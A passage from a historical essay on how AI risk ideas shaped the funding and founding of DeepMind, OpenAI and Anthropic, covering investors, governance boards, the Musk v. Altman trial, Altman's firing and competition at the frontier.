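### Who paid, and who stopped paying

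According to Hodson, DeepMind raised £2 million in its first round, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Business Insider reports that Thiel invested about $2.25 million, which is roughly the same amount. So 70 percent of the round came through the community's conference.

Jaan Tallinn is often named with Thiel as a founding investor, but he corrected this in a LessWrong comment under the heading *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. His fund invested only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company, worth about $6 million at the price Google later paid.

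| Investor | When | Known amount | Link to the AI risk community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel, Founders Fund | 2010 | £1.4m in the first round | Direct: the Summit and Yudkowsky's introduction |
| Jaan Tallinn | Second and third rounds | About 1% of the company | Direct: already a backer of the Singularity Institute |
| Li Ka-shing, Horizons Ventures | Early, exact date unclear | Unknown | None known |
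| Elon Musk | After meeting Hassabis in 2012 | A small stake | Doubtful |

Musk is the hardest to classify. *The control key* (2023), an article in TIME, describes how he met Hassabis at a conference in 2012 and later showed him his rocket factory. Musk said that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war or an asteroid strike, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. The founder of an AI company thus passed the warning on to Musk, an investor, two years before Musk publicly praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

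Thiel stopped funding DeepMind after about two years. According to a LessWrong post titled *Book review*, another summary of Mallaby's biography, he had liked the company in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would back it. By late 2012 he found it too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer thought "too mainstream" was a bizarre complaint for 2012, but AlexNet had just won the ImageNet contest and large technology companies were starting to compete for the same researchers.

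Their competition drove up salaries. Hassabis was spending half his time in California looking for money, and hated it. Musk tried to buy DeepMind, and Facebook offered more than Google did. Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and chose Google mainly because it could promise enough computing power. Musk may have helped bring Google in by boasting about his stake in DeepMind to Google co-founder Larry Page.

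Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson gives the price as $600 million. *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, a post by Greylock, an investment firm that Suleyman later joined, gives it as $650 million, and The Times Magazine gives it as £400 million, about $660 million at the time. Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000 percent return.

Hodson and Mallaby disagree about whether DeepMind had to sell itself. Hodson wrote that it had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by making games. Mallaby describes DeepMind as running into the limits of its funding. He also told Axios, in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), that Google and Hassabis had later fought back well against OpenAI. Mallaby is the better guide to Hassabis's reasons, because Hassabis refused to speak to Hodson, but Mallaby's account also depends more on Hassabis's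 memory. Both could be right if DeepMind had enough money for the next year but far too little for the next ten. In 2017 alone it lost £282 million, 141 times what it had raised in its first round.

### DeepMind without the Summit

Hassabis would almost certainly have tried to start an AI company anyway. He had spent over a decade preparing for it, and none of that preparation came from Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

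Legg's case is less clear. Hagey writes that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders, who can only be Legg. But in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Legg told Dwarkesh Patel that around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he formed his beliefs about when AGI would come. Kurzweil, who published the book before the Singularity Institute existed, persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, making it more and more worthwhile to invent methods that exploit them. Legg seems to have got his confidence in AGI from Kurzweil, and perhaps some of his worry about it from Yudkowsky.

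The community made the most difference to DeepMind's funding. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post by an investor who looks at a couple of thousand startups a year, lists good reasons for refusing Hassabis in 2010, including that he had no product, no revenue and no path to revenue. The investor would have refused too. The post also lists Hassabis's lack of experience as a founder, but this is wrong, since he had run a company for seven years, though not a successful one. The website Neuron Makers calls the plan "close to unfundable" by the usual logic of venture capital.

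Few companies can fairly be compared with DeepMind. The closest is Vicarious, a Californian startup that also set out in 2010 to build human-like AI from ideas about the brain. Thiel's Founders Fund was among its first backers too, which suggests that very few investors were willing to fund such a company in 2010 and 2011. But in August 2012 Vicarious raised $15 million, several times what DeepMind had raised in its first round. Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, led the round, years before it began funding work on AI risk. So by 2012 a company of this type could raise large sums outside Thiel's circle, though still only in Silicon Valley.

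So if Hassabis had missed Thiel, he might have started the company with the £600,000 that others put into the first round, assuming they would have invested without Thiel. Otherwise, he would probably have had to wait until interest in neural networks took off in late 2012. A reasonable estimate is that the company would have started between a few months and two years later than it did.

A delay of two years might have stopped DeepMind altogether. Hodson thinks its greatest accomplishment may have been hiring very good researchers early, many of them in Europe, where Google and Facebook were not yet looking. A founder who began hiring in 2013 would have had to compete with both for researchers. Some of DeepMind's team might then have gone directly to Google, and much the same people would have worked on much the same problems, but without a separate company whose goal was AGI. In that case,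 AI progress would have been delayed by much less than two years.

Legg's own estimate is close to this. He told Patel that with DeepMind "maybe we've sped things up a bit", but that many of the same things would have happened before long without it. Researchers about to publish a result often find that somebody else has a very similar one. He pointed out that the ImageNet contest, which AlexNet won, attracted a lot of investment to the field and had nothing to do with DeepMind, though he said AlphaGo, which did come from DeepMind, "changed some people's minds". Legg has an obvious interest in a low estimate, and he is describing particular discoveries, which are easier to replace than a company that shows investors what an AGI laboratory can sell for.

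### The safety team

Legg wanted DeepMind to work on safety from the start, but he struggled to find people to do it. His first safety hire, in about 2013, was a researcher who had already published on AGI safety. Even he agreed to work on safety only part-time, because he feared that giving up capability research altogether would damage his career. The safety team was still tiny at the end of 2016.

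Legg argues that the group did more good than its size would suggest, because AGI was a fringe term and papers on its dangers from a respected laboratory made it less embarrassing for other researchers to take up the subject. He said it was hard to judge whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capability. The group continued after the sale to Google, and by 2023 its methods included studying the inner workings of models, attacking them to find faults and testing them for dangerous abilities.

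The AI risk community deserves more credit for DeepMind's safety team than for the company itself. Hassabis could eventually have found other money, but a founder who had not spent years around people worried about AGI would have had little reason to look for a safety researcher in 2013, when few other companies were looking for one.

### The attempt to keep AGI out of Google's sole control

Hassabis hoped that the best AI researchers would work together in a single careful project, like the Manhattan Project, to avoid a race. Selling to Google made this plan harder to trust, since one corporation would own the result. According to Hodson's source, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It placed any core AGI technology DeepMind created under an Ethics Board and stopped Google from taking the intellectual property unilaterally.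 Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. Nobody published the names of the other members.

Suleyman pressed hardest for it, according to the LessWrong review. He cared more about hospitals and jobs than about superintelligence, so the early AI risk community cannot take all the credit for the idea.

A weakness of the agreement, easier to see now, is that it applied only to AGI. A company can make a great deal of money from AI long before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived, and until then the contract left Google free to run DeepMind like any other subsidiary. The board's first known setback came after Hassabis invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to a safety meeting at SpaceX, where they heard DeepMind's plans. Both then backed OpenAI, and Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him.

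A smaller case showed how reliable Google's promises were. Suleyman had set up an independent panel to oversee DeepMind's work with British hospitals, and in 2016 he wrote that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or products. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017, reportedly because he thought the panel was window-dressing, though its chairman defended it. In November 2018 Google announced it was absorbing the health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said no contract would move without the hospitals' consent.

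DeepMind kept negotiating for a more independent legal structure until Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory. Millicosm calls the oversight plan "a complete failure" because the committee no longer exists and Google sells military technology to the government.

Hassabis stepped down as head of DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chairman. He told staff that AGI felt "close at hand", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Under Legg's 2009 plan, this would be the time to put safety first. The new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Google's chief executive, said that DeepMind's mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, but it had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

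Hassabis now wants oversight from outside the companies. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a LessWrong post, collects responses to his plan for a voluntary regulator, which would see new models up to 30 days before release. One reader, Eli Tyre, asked whether a company could avoid review by keeping a model private and using it to build stronger ones.

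## Whether fear of AI risk created OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to buy DeepMind before Google bought it. Less than two years after Google's purchase, he helped start a rival, OpenAI, with founders including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory. Musk later fell out with the others and sued them, and the case made public many of their emails to one another since 2015.

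Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had taken about $38 million he gave to a charity and used it to build a business. According to Fortune (2026), he wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure. The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and that the judge accepted its finding on 18 May and dismissed his claims. The jurors never had to decide whether the founders had broken promises to him (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*), so the verdict doesn't settle why OpenAI began.

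The emails are better evidence than the testimony because the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit. They are still an incomplete record, since the two sides chose many of them to suit their own cases, and the founders also talked by phone and in person.

### From Bostrom's book to the first emails

Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, where people from the AI risk community met the founders of DeepMind and leading academic and company researchers. Sutskever, then at Google, also attended. The open letter from the meeting called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Even the sceptic Yann LeCun signed it, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer feared catastrophe.

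Altman, who ran the startup funder Y Combinator, began writing about AI risk on his blog in February 2015 and recommended Bostrom's book. He ended the second of two posts by thanking the people who had read his drafts, including Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI. Altman was therefore discussing AI risk with members of the AI risk community three months before he wrote to Musk about a laboratory.

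In that first email, of 25 May, Altman made the argument Ngo later criticised, that nobody could stop AI and so someone other than Google should build it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection posted on LessWrong, includes the rest of the email. Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the 50 best researchers. He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the staff earn the kind of money a successful startup pays. He did not mention catastrophe. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

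In a fuller plan a month later, Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people decide how to use the technology: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation already funded Karnofsky's work. Altman also seems to have been preparing a public letter in favour of regulating AI. He suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory was running, when more people might support it. Musk agreed to everything.

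### Safety, Google and recruitment

The founders made some of their safety proposals in private, with no public audience to impress. Hayden Field's list of trial exhibits for The Verge, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, describes several. In October 2015, Altman proposed that he and Musk be the first members of a Safety Board, which would hold a "second key" to the release of anything dangerous. In November he wanted bylaws requiring the directors' consent before the laboratory released technology that might threaten humanity. Musk decided to give the project his time and his name, even if doing so somewhat harmed Tesla and SpaceX. If he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he wrote, "action should follow belief".

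OpenAI's founders worried most about one company or person controlling AI. Musk suggested calling the laboratory Freemind, to contrast with what he saw as DeepMind's plan to rule everyone. He and Altman drafted opening paragraphs for the launch that warned about concentrated power and did not mention AI escaping human control. Their remedy was to spread AI widely. Brockman later told Wired that if many AI systems had similar abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. The early AI risk writers mostly feared a system that nobody could control, and spreading AI widely does not help with that. OpenAI's founders shared these writers' belief that AGI would decide humanity's future, but they did not follow their advice.

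Musk gave a simpler explanation in court, testifying that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who prefers humans to digital life (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also said that Page never spoke to him again after he recruited Sutskever from Google (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). Musk dated the quarrel to 2015, but he had tried to buy DeepMind before then, so the quarrel can't have been the start of his concern.

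Musk's testimony also served his case. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he told the jury that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to profit from it. He then acknowledged that his company xAI is for-profit. OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes".

The emails support Musk's account of the rivalry. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would have to hire the best people in the world or lose. He wanted a new laboratory to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that researchers elsewhere would notice. This evidence strongly supports the critics' claim that fear of DeepMind produced OpenAI, at least in Musk's case.

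The rivalry with Google was part of the fear of AI. Musk and Altman had no search engine to protect, and OpenAI had nothing to sell. They cared about Google's lead because they thought the first AGI might give its owner power over everyone else, a main idea in Bostrom's book.

Fear of AI also helped the founders recruit. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 a year, and the day after the launch it added $100,000 each because Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers. One team member had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook, and Sutskever testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). OpenAI could not match these offers, so it offered researchers a cause. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent. Sutskever defended publishing everything, at least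 for a while, partly "for recruitment purposes". Two years later Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool. Still, the researchers who gave up most of their pay for this cause presumably believed in it.

### The fight over control and money

By the end of 2016 Musk doubted a nonprofit could win. He wrote to colleagues at his brain-implant company that OpenAI lacked urgency and that its legal form might have been a mistake. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what the laboratory needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI". The list included the best AI results in the world every year, 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware, but nothing specifically about safety. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for AGI.

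That summer the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company. Musk wanted to be chief executive with a majority of the shares, and said he would give up control later. In September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that they had been careless about this. They said that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and that they should not create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. They admitted that the hope of getting rich in two or three years had been driving their decisions. They told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

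Musk broke off the talks within minutes and said he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying. According to Wang, Altman testified that the founders had once asked Musk what would happen to the company if he died while in control, and that Musk thought he might leave it to his children.

Fear of someone else's AGI thus easily became a reason for each founder to seek power or deny it to the others. Musk next proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. He forwarded an email from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher he had hired away from OpenAI, who thought only Tesla could pay for a serious challenge to Google. Karpathy also warned that a laboratory too poor to compete might "be making things worse" if it kept publishing, because Google could immediately copy its results. The other founders refused, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

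Two months later OpenAI adopted a charter. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It also said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocating safety would not be enough. In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In the draft announcement, OpenAI attributed the change to the cost of computing, for which it expected to need billions of dollars.

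### How close each founder was to the AI risk community

Musk had the most contact with the AI risk community, through its conference and his donation for research, but Hassabis had warned him about AI before Musk read Bostrom. Musk also likes to run things, which may have been another reason he helped found OpenAI.

Altman read Bostrom, met him at least once in 2015, and showed his drafts to MIRI's director. This evidence from the time gives some support to his later statement that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, though Altman mentioned neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI in his first two emails about the laboratory. Much else about Altman was unrelated to the AI risk community. His job was to help people start ambitious companies, and his colleagues wondered how AGI fitted with his political plans.

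Sutskever's belief in AGI came from his own research. He was one of AlexNet's three creators, and in 2017 he argued that neural networks had been right all along and had only needed faster hardware. The AI risk community may have influenced what he thought AGI would mean for the world. He signed the Puerto Rico letter and knew Alexander's argument about a sudden jump in AI's abilities well enough to discuss it in its own terms. He would very probably have worked on neural networks anyway, most likely at Google.

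Brockman has the weakest documented connection. He had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and did much of OpenAI's early hiring. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", but by then he had been working alongside Amodei and other safety researchers at OpenAI.

### Open Philanthropy's board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years. This was 60 times its grant to MIRI in 2016 and more than four times what the whole AI safety field spent that year. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this larger grant.

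Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Being closely involved would let Open Philanthropy encourage alignment research and help it understand what was coming, and it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It acknowledged having disagreed with OpenAI's original message about spreading AI widely, but thought the disagreement had since faded. Its explanation cites Alexander's post against openness, but does not discuss whether the money, or the approval that came with it, might make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

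Open Philanthropy also disclosed close ties to OpenAI. Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both researchers were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. It had relied largely on its advisers' views to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the most important laboratories, so two of those advisers worked for a laboratory they were helping to judge.

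The critic Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, doubted that OpenAI needed Open Philanthropy's money and argued that it was really getting an endorsement as a safety project. His reading was reasonable when OpenAI was advertising $1 billion in commitments, a figure Musk had insisted on so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless beside Google. But Musk's gifts came to only about $38 million. He usually gave $5 million a quarter, and in August 2017 he told his money manager to hold the payment back. Open Philanthropy was giving half as much as Musk just as he became unreliable, so its money mattered more than Hoffman could have known, and Open Philanthropy is more responsible for what OpenAI did next.

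Karnofsky's influence as a director is hard to judge. In September 2017 Altman told one of Musk's aides that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and might give much more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had promised nothing. Karnofsky was still on the board when OpenAI created the capped-profit company in 2019. The nonprofit's directors kept legal control of the company, and only those without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Karnofsky may have helped secure these protections, but the founders had discussed similar ones in 2015, before he had any role.

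Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife and her brother had left the company to help found Anthropic. Early in 2023, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he considered the OpenAI grant one of Open Philanthropy's better ones. This was ten months before the board fired Sam Altman, who returned within days. Karnofsky agreed that faster AI was bad, other things being equal, but thought OpenAI cared more about the risks than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place.

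### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Two of the four had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined OpenAI's board in the year Karnofsky left, and Tasha McCauley had served on it with him. The other two were Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora.

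Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's dishonesty, which he had earlier said filled 52 pages. In The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he describes Altman's conduct as "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. So safety was one of his reasons, but his complaint was about honesty, and a director with no interest in AI risk could have made it.

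The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but he returned within days. According to Calcalist, employees threatened to resign in large numbers, investors revolted, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his staff. Sutskever changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. He, Toner and McCauley left the board.

Open Philanthropy had hoped its board seat would give it influence when it mattered most. But by 2023, OpenAI's researchers and its main investor could leave and take the work with them, so legal control of the nonprofit gave the board little power. Toner and McCauley argued similarly in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves when doing so conflicts with profits. Toner also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The episode does not prove that the seat was worthless from the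 start, since only the independent directors could challenge Altman. But after the attempt to remove him, the directors closest to the AI risk community lost their seats, and Altman was more secure than before.

### OpenAI without the warnings

Several people had to agree before OpenAI could exist. Altman testified that he almost didn't start it because Google seemed so far ahead. Fortune (2026) reported before the trial that he texted Musk in February 2023, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you". That same month, Altman publicly credited Yudkowsky for the decision to found it. He was trying to placate Musk in the text and was probably teasing Yudkowsky in the tweet, but both statements could be true, since OpenAI could have needed both Musk's money and Yudkowsky's ideas.

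Suppose Musk, Altman and Sutskever would each have had an even chance of helping to found OpenAI if nobody had warned them about AI. If they had decided independently, the chance of all three taking part would have been one in eight. But they influenced one another, and Musk helped to persuade Sutskever, so on these assumptions the chance would be between one in eight and one in two. The even chances are invented. They are probably too high for Musk, who gave his money and time because he thought AI might threaten human existence, and may be too low for Altman, who liked many kinds of large projects.

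Without the warnings about AI risk, OpenAI would probably not have opened in 2015. Google would still have had competitors, since Facebook already had an AI laboratory and Musk had a commercial reason to develop AI for Tesla's cars. But those companies wanted AI for their own products. A separate organisation aimed directly at AGI was much less likely to appear, because very few investors in 2015 would have funded one without a planned product. Sutskever might have stayed at Google and done some of the same research there, with more chips but less freedom to choose how to use them.

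Without the community, DeepMind might also have started later or not at all. Musk would then have had less to be afraid of, and he might not have heard about the danger from Hassabis.

If Altman had raised money for an AGI laboratory without any argument about risk, he would probably have built an ordinary startup, with no cap on investors' returns and no nonprofit board that could overrule them. Such a company might have grown faster at first. In early 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating to OpenAI and a "very large appetite" for investing in it, but its nonprofit form kept that investment out until 2019.

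An ordinary startup would have had more trouble attracting safety researchers such as Amodei and Christiano, and without them it would have missed their work on language models as well as on safety. It would also have had to match salaries at Google and Facebook. OpenAI's founders avoided this by telling recruits that they would be doing the right thing.

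## What Anthropic's founding did to competition at the frontier

OpenAI's founders had recruited safety researchers by telling them they would be doing the right thing, but by the end of 2020 some of those researchers no longer believed it. Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, left with his sister Daniela, the vice-president of safety and policy, and in 2021 they launched a rival, Anthropic. At least nine more OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

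Fear of AI had helped produce a third company, Anthropic. Its founders hoped it would make the other companies more careful, but its critics think it mainly gave them another reason to hurry.

### The split and the first money

Anthropic's staff have usually described the split as a disagreement over safety. Karen Hao accepts this in her history of OpenAI but thinks it was also about power. Amodei had argued for scaling up language models as fast as possible and keeping them private while his team made them safe. Instead, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. In Hao's account, Amodei and others complained to individual directors that Altman had made such decisions in advance while letting people who objected think they had a say.

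The group left in a hurry because of the scaling laws, which some of its members had worked out at OpenAI. If models improved predictably with more computing power, each generation would cost far more than the last, and a company that started late might never raise enough to catch up. One member of the group told Hao, "we're on a clock". They would have needed to catch up even just to study the strongest models, so their hurry doesn't prove that they wanted to win.

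In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, who already financed MIRI, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part. Amodei said the company expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". A second round raised $580 million in April 2022, when the company had about 40 employees. Anthropic said the round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, which collapsed seven months later. Two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested. Tallinn later said that FTX had bought $500 million of non-voting shares. If so, FTX supplied about 71 percent of the $704 million raised in the two rounds.

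Critics often ask Tallinn why he funds AI companies if he is worried about AI. He replied on LessWrong that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He invests in AI companies and spends the proceeds on safety, which gives him the most to spend if AI progresses quickly, when he thinks his grants are needed most. He conceded that safety-minded investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure. He also said he had hesitated because investing would signal approval of the company, a concern he discussed with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI around that time. But he did not think it was obvious that the world would be better if he had refused.

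His argument is strong for the first round, since investors could see what the founders had done with GPT-3. It is weaker for the second, because in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, few venture capitalists would have put $500 million into a 40-person company with no product.

Tallinn also thinks the founders preferred investors like him because they did not want venture capitalists' need for profit to shape their early strategy. If he is right, Anthropic was under less pressure to earn revenue than it might have been with ordinary investors, which made it easier not to sell the chatbot it trained in spring 2022. His investment may therefore have slowed the race slightly in 2022, even though it helped create a competitor that sped it up later.

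### Why a safety company builds frontier models

The founders explained their reasoning in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They thought some of the most serious problems, such as a system that deceives its makers, might appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods also need strong models. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer, and a weak model can't argue well enough to show whether the method works. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, somebody careful would need to have one to prove it. Renting another company's model would not be enough, because researchers have to retrain a model and look inside it.

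Anthropic's founders admitted that safety research on frontier models might speed up the technology they feared. But they also thought too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind everyone else's.

They also admitted that they did not know how hard it is to make AI safe. If it is easy, they wrote, then what Anthropic does matters much less. If it is hard but possible, Anthropic's research could help prevent a catastrophe. If it is practically impossible, the company's job would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm", so the world could stop anyone from building dangerous systems. Anthropic would then have to argue against developing the product it makes its money from. They said the company should act as though this worst case might be true until it had good evidence against it.

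The founders also hoped to influence their competitors, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". A company that competes for the same customers and researchers can adopt a safety measure and show that a profitable business can afford it, and rivals then look careless until they adopt it too. An outside institute can only recommend the measure.

### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

Even a careful competitor can make others hurry. Suppose a company would like an extra month to test a new model, but will take it only if there is less than a 20 percent chance that a rival releases something better in that time. If each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of doing so, then with two rivals the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, and the company waits. With three rivals the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, and the company releases at once, however careful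 the third rival is.

But if everyone knows the third rival never releases anything better than what others already sell, it adds no pressure, and the company takes its month. Anthropic could therefore have studied very strong models with little effect on the race if it had kept to such a policy and its rivals had believed it would.

Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier, according to a LessWrong user who read his comment before it disappeared. The writer Gwern Branwen discussed the subject at length with Amodei in October 2022, and understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to move first. A critic of the company reported that Singh had the same impression. When the LessWrong user asked Anthropic employees whether the company had such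 a policy, some said it had never been a commitment, only what the company was generally trying to do at the time.

Anthropic's published documents support the employees. In 2021 the company said its goal was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. *Core views* says Anthropic generally didn't publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Its example was the first version of Claude, which Anthropic trained in spring 2022, kept for safety research, and released only once publicly available systems had nearly caught up. This describes a general aim and one decision, not a rule.

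A month after *Core views*, the news site TechCrunch obtained a presentation in which Anthropic told prospective investors it planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day. A company that kept such a model private would struggle to earn back a billion dollars. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said the model beat its competitors on most of the usual tests.

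Amodei most likely described a policy honestly to people who mattered to him but did not make clear that it could change. Three listeners who talk to different people are unlikely to have invented the same policy, and Anthropic did hold Claude back when releasing it would have made money and won attention. The LessWrong user listed other possibilities, ranging from careless listeners to deliberate lies, but argued that it matters less than it seems which one is right. In each case, influential people left conversations with Amodei feeling reassured about something that turned out to be false, so others should be slower to feel reassured by him.

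Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, was more forgiving. He accepts in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that a broken promise would be a reason to doubt the company's other commitments. But he thinks its reluctance to push the frontier was genuine and gave way under pressure, which he considers different from breaking a promise. This distinction is fair to Amodei, but it does not help predict whether Anthropic's current intentions will survive the next few years of competition.

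### The hurried release of ChatGPT

Anthropic affected its rivals before it had sold anything. Hao reported that in autumn 2022 OpenAI's leaders heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and in November they told staff to launch their own within weeks. OpenAI had been preparing to release GPT-4, but it quickly put a chat interface on an older model and released it as ChatGPT on 30 November.

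Anthropic had a chatbot and was deliberately keeping it private. But OpenAI could not know how long this would last, so the restraint did little to reassure it. In the example of the three rivals, a policy of waiting reduces the pressure only if the others know about it and believe it. Mostly investors and friends of Anthropic seem to have known about its policy, and OpenAI's executives had recently fallen out with Anthropic's founders.

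OpenAI also had to worry about Google, which had an unreleased chatbot too, and it had its own product to sell. Fear of Anthropic therefore probably affected the month OpenAI released ChatGPT more than whether it did so at all. The timing still mattered, because ChatGPT's success frightened Google into declaring a "code red" and persuaded Meta to spend heavily on language models.

### From follower to leader

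Anthropic's place among its rivals has changed a great deal since then.

| Date | What Anthropic did | Its position |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Trained the first Claude and kept it private | Ahead of public systems, by its own account |
| March 2023 | Released Claude | Behind GPT-4, released the same month |
| July 2023 | Released Claude 2 | Behind GPT-4, though it could read longer documents |
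| March 2024 | Released Claude 3 Opus | Ahead of GPT-4 on most standard tests, by its own account |
| October 2024 | Released a tool that let Claude operate a computer | First of the leading companies to do so |
| November 2026 | Released Claude Fable 5.2 | First on Epoch AI's index with 174, against 169 for OpenAI's best; about level with a newer OpenAI model a week later |

Until early 2024 Anthropic behaved much as Moskovitz and Gwern expected. When Claude 3 came out, one defender on the Effective Altruism Forum dismissed the claims about it as advertising, and said that being slightly better on a few selected tests a year after GPT-4 would hardly speed up the race. Another reader answered that rivals respond to what customers believe, and that early users found it noticeably better. Whoever was right about Claude 3, the defence no longer holds, because on Epoch's index, which combines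 many tests, Anthropic and OpenAI were taking the lead from each other within days.

According to its securities filing, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. On 19 November it sold shares to the public for the first time. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, put the proceeds at more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised this way, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. With such obligations, Anthropic can't easily go back to releasing second-best models, because it has to pay its suppliers whether or not customers prefer a rival's product.

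Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). This is only one insider's account.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's attempt to set an example began in earnest in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would have to add stricter protections against misuse and theft before going further. It called each set of protections an AI Safety Level.

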